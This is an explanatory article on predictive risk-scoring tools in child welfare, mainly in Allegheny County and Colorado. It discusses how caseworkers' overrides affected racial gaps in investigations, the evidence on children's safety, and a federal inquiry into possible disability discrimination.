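Cheng and colleagues compared staff's decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more, the range the tool labels high risk. Under that policy, staff would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool actually investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

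*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison after the county supplied corrected data. The table shows the new figures. Its last row shows what the gap would be if the county investigated only the children under the first default.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
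|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, default cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The cutoff of 15 makes the tool look somewhat worse than it should. In the corrected data, that cutoff would mean investigating about 59% of these children, while staff investigated 47%. But the tool's gap is still wider than the staff's in the last row, where following the tool would mean investigating far fewer children than staff did.

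The first two rows show that the gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool. Staff's overrides kept the tool from widening the gap, but this matters mainly if the county would otherwise have automated the decision, and the county says it never lets the tool decide alone.

Staff overrode the score differently for Black and white children. In the original data, they declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children despite a score of 15 or more, and investigated 13.1% despite a lower score. For white children, the figures were 17.6% and 19.5%. Compared with following the tool alone, overrides therefore lowered the investigation rate for Black children by about 9 percentage points and raised it for white children by about 2. In Kentucky, by contrast, selective compliance had worked against Black defendants.

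### The workers' own reasons

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors. Nine of the thirteen said the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public services and too low if they didn't. One pointed out that families with private insurance go to private therapists, whose records the county doesn't have. Black families tend to have more contact with public services, so a worker who corrects for this will narrow the racial gap even without thinking about race.

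Staff also said that the tool did not use what the caller had just reported. One worker expected a high score for a family with many earlier reports, and the family scored 20. She still wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the same research, a worker says that a prison term ten years ago is not relevant now.

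Seven of the staff said they didn't base decisions on a family's race. Five call workers did consider race, but as a reason to question the caller's report. One gave the example of a caller who is shocked to hear a Black parent swear at a child who hasn't been harmed.

These explanations may not account for the earlier decisions. Staff gave them at least three years later, while using a newer version of the tool and after the researchers had shown them figures on the racial gap. Some of the staff's beliefs about the tool may also be wrong. According to the county, receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families.

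*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) avoids the problem of hindsight by using transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores, and they seldom changed a decision to match the score. Much like the Allegheny staff, those who disagreed with a score said that the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and didn't account for context. Their reasons may be sound, but they could also have been defending decisions they had already made.

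### Whether a smaller gap protects children

Investigating both groups at the same rate satisfies independence, but it may leave more children in danger in one group. Suppose that 30 of every 100 Black children and 20 of every 100 white children in these reports are in danger, perhaps because more of the Black families are poor. If workers investigate 20 in each group and always choose correctly, 10 Black children in danger still get no help. But an investigation can frighten a family and lead to a child's removal, so investigating more Black families isn't necessarily better for them.

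The first analysis seemed to support this objection. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the county removed the child within two years or received another report within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and staff were right for 46.5%, so the staff's narrowing of the gap appeared to have made decisions less accurate.

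The corrected data reversed that result, with 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate. The measure is also doubtful because investigating a family makes a removal more likely, which can make the decision to investigate look correct. Staff objected that some new reports come from divorced parents retaliating against each other, and that some children enter foster care because of family conflict rather than abuse. The staff were looking for immediate dangers, such as a home without food.

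Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points, from 10.9 to 7.6. This change is larger than the one in the table above, perhaps because they studied a longer period and counted reports instead of children. The overall gap later widened again, but the reduction among families with the highest scores lasted.

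They also looked at two kinds of error, as a share of all reports:

| Error | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but a child entered foster care within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigation that confirmed no allegation | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Both kinds of error fell for both groups, so the gap doesn't seem to have narrowed by making Black children less safe. But the county still missed more than twice as many cases among Black children as among white children, and missed cases fell less for Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimate that, without the tool, Black children were 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to be investigated than white children with the same chance of entering foster care if left at home. With the tool, the difference was 6 to 7 points.

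Their evidence has weaknesses. Two of the three researchers built the tool and have a financial interest in a data analytics company. The study had no comparison county, although unnecessary investigations did not fall similarly for reports of abuse, which the tool didn't affect. Foster care is also an imperfect sign of maltreatment, because the decision to remove a child may be biased.

The gap narrowed most among families with scores of 18 or more, where the default left staff the least discretion. This is compatible with the finding that overrides narrowed the gap, because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose that without the default, staff would investigate 60% of Black families and 50% of white families with very high scores. If the default leads them to investigate half of the families they would otherwise have left out in each group, the rates become 80% and 75%, and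 the gap falls from 10 points to 5. Following the tool in every case would still widen the countywide gap, because Black families more often have high scores.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Hospital records offer a better test of children's safety because child welfare staff don't decide which children are injured. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used them in a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Vaithianathan and colleagues had developed the county's tool, which, like Allegheny's, scored the risk of removal within two years from 1 to 20, but it had no default decisions.

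Each weekday, teams of about five workers reviewed new reports and agreed on which families to investigate. A computer randomly assigned each family's score to be shown to the team or hidden, and the family kept that assignment if someone reported it again. The trial included 4,681 children. Workers didn't have to consult the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

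Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. Access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely significant at the usual statistical threshold. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but this estimate narrowly misses that threshold. The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%.

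The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index or the comparison of extreme cases. Children did no better when a technical problem hid a score that the team should have seen, which supports the result. The numbers of removals and new reports didn't detectably change, though the trial was too small to reveal even a fairly large effect on removals.

The effects on racial gaps are much less certain, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, workers investigated Black children nearly twice as often as others, even at the same predicted risk. With the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and there was no sign that these children came to more harm. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

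Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by at least half, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a software error.

### Using a score without following it

When the Colorado teams could see the score, their investigations shifted towards children who were more likely to come to harm. They still investigated about 30% of reports, and they investigated high-scoring families no more often than they did without the score. A compliance rate would therefore have suggested that they ignored the tool.

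Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. Workers who had the score seem to have talked more about who was living in the home and what had changed since earlier reports. The score summarised a history they would otherwise have had to piece together, so they may have had more attention left for the new allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, which fits this explanation.

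A high score also doesn't mean that another visit would help. In the previous year, investigators had visited 30% of the children with the highest score. The score estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home, but workers had to judge what an investigation would achieve. They also knew what the caller had just said. Their training included the example of a family with a long record and a new allegation too minor to meet the legal standard.

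In simulations, making workers investigate every high-scoring family would probably have led to worse results and more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. The researchers couldn't legally test this by letting the algorithm decide alone. The result may also depend on the setting, since the workers decided in groups and knew what information went into the score.

### The federal inquiry

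Allegheny County still appears to use its tool. In 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues described the third version, introduced in July 2019, as the latest. Oregon stopped using a similar tool, and California dropped plans for one, partly because of concerns about racial equity.

In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Allegheny County's tool could lead to discrimination against families with disabilities (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny*, 2023). WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints the previous autumn. The tool's first version used records of public mental health treatment, so a parent's psychiatric disability could have affected the family's score.

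*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter article that strongly opposes such tools, reports that the Justice Department had published no findings by July 2026. The studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Rittenhouse and colleagues compared families by race, not by disability, so nobody yet knows whether staff overrides protect disabled parents from scores that are too high. The article also reports that the federal government is offering state and tribal agencies up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 each to try predictive tools in child welfare.
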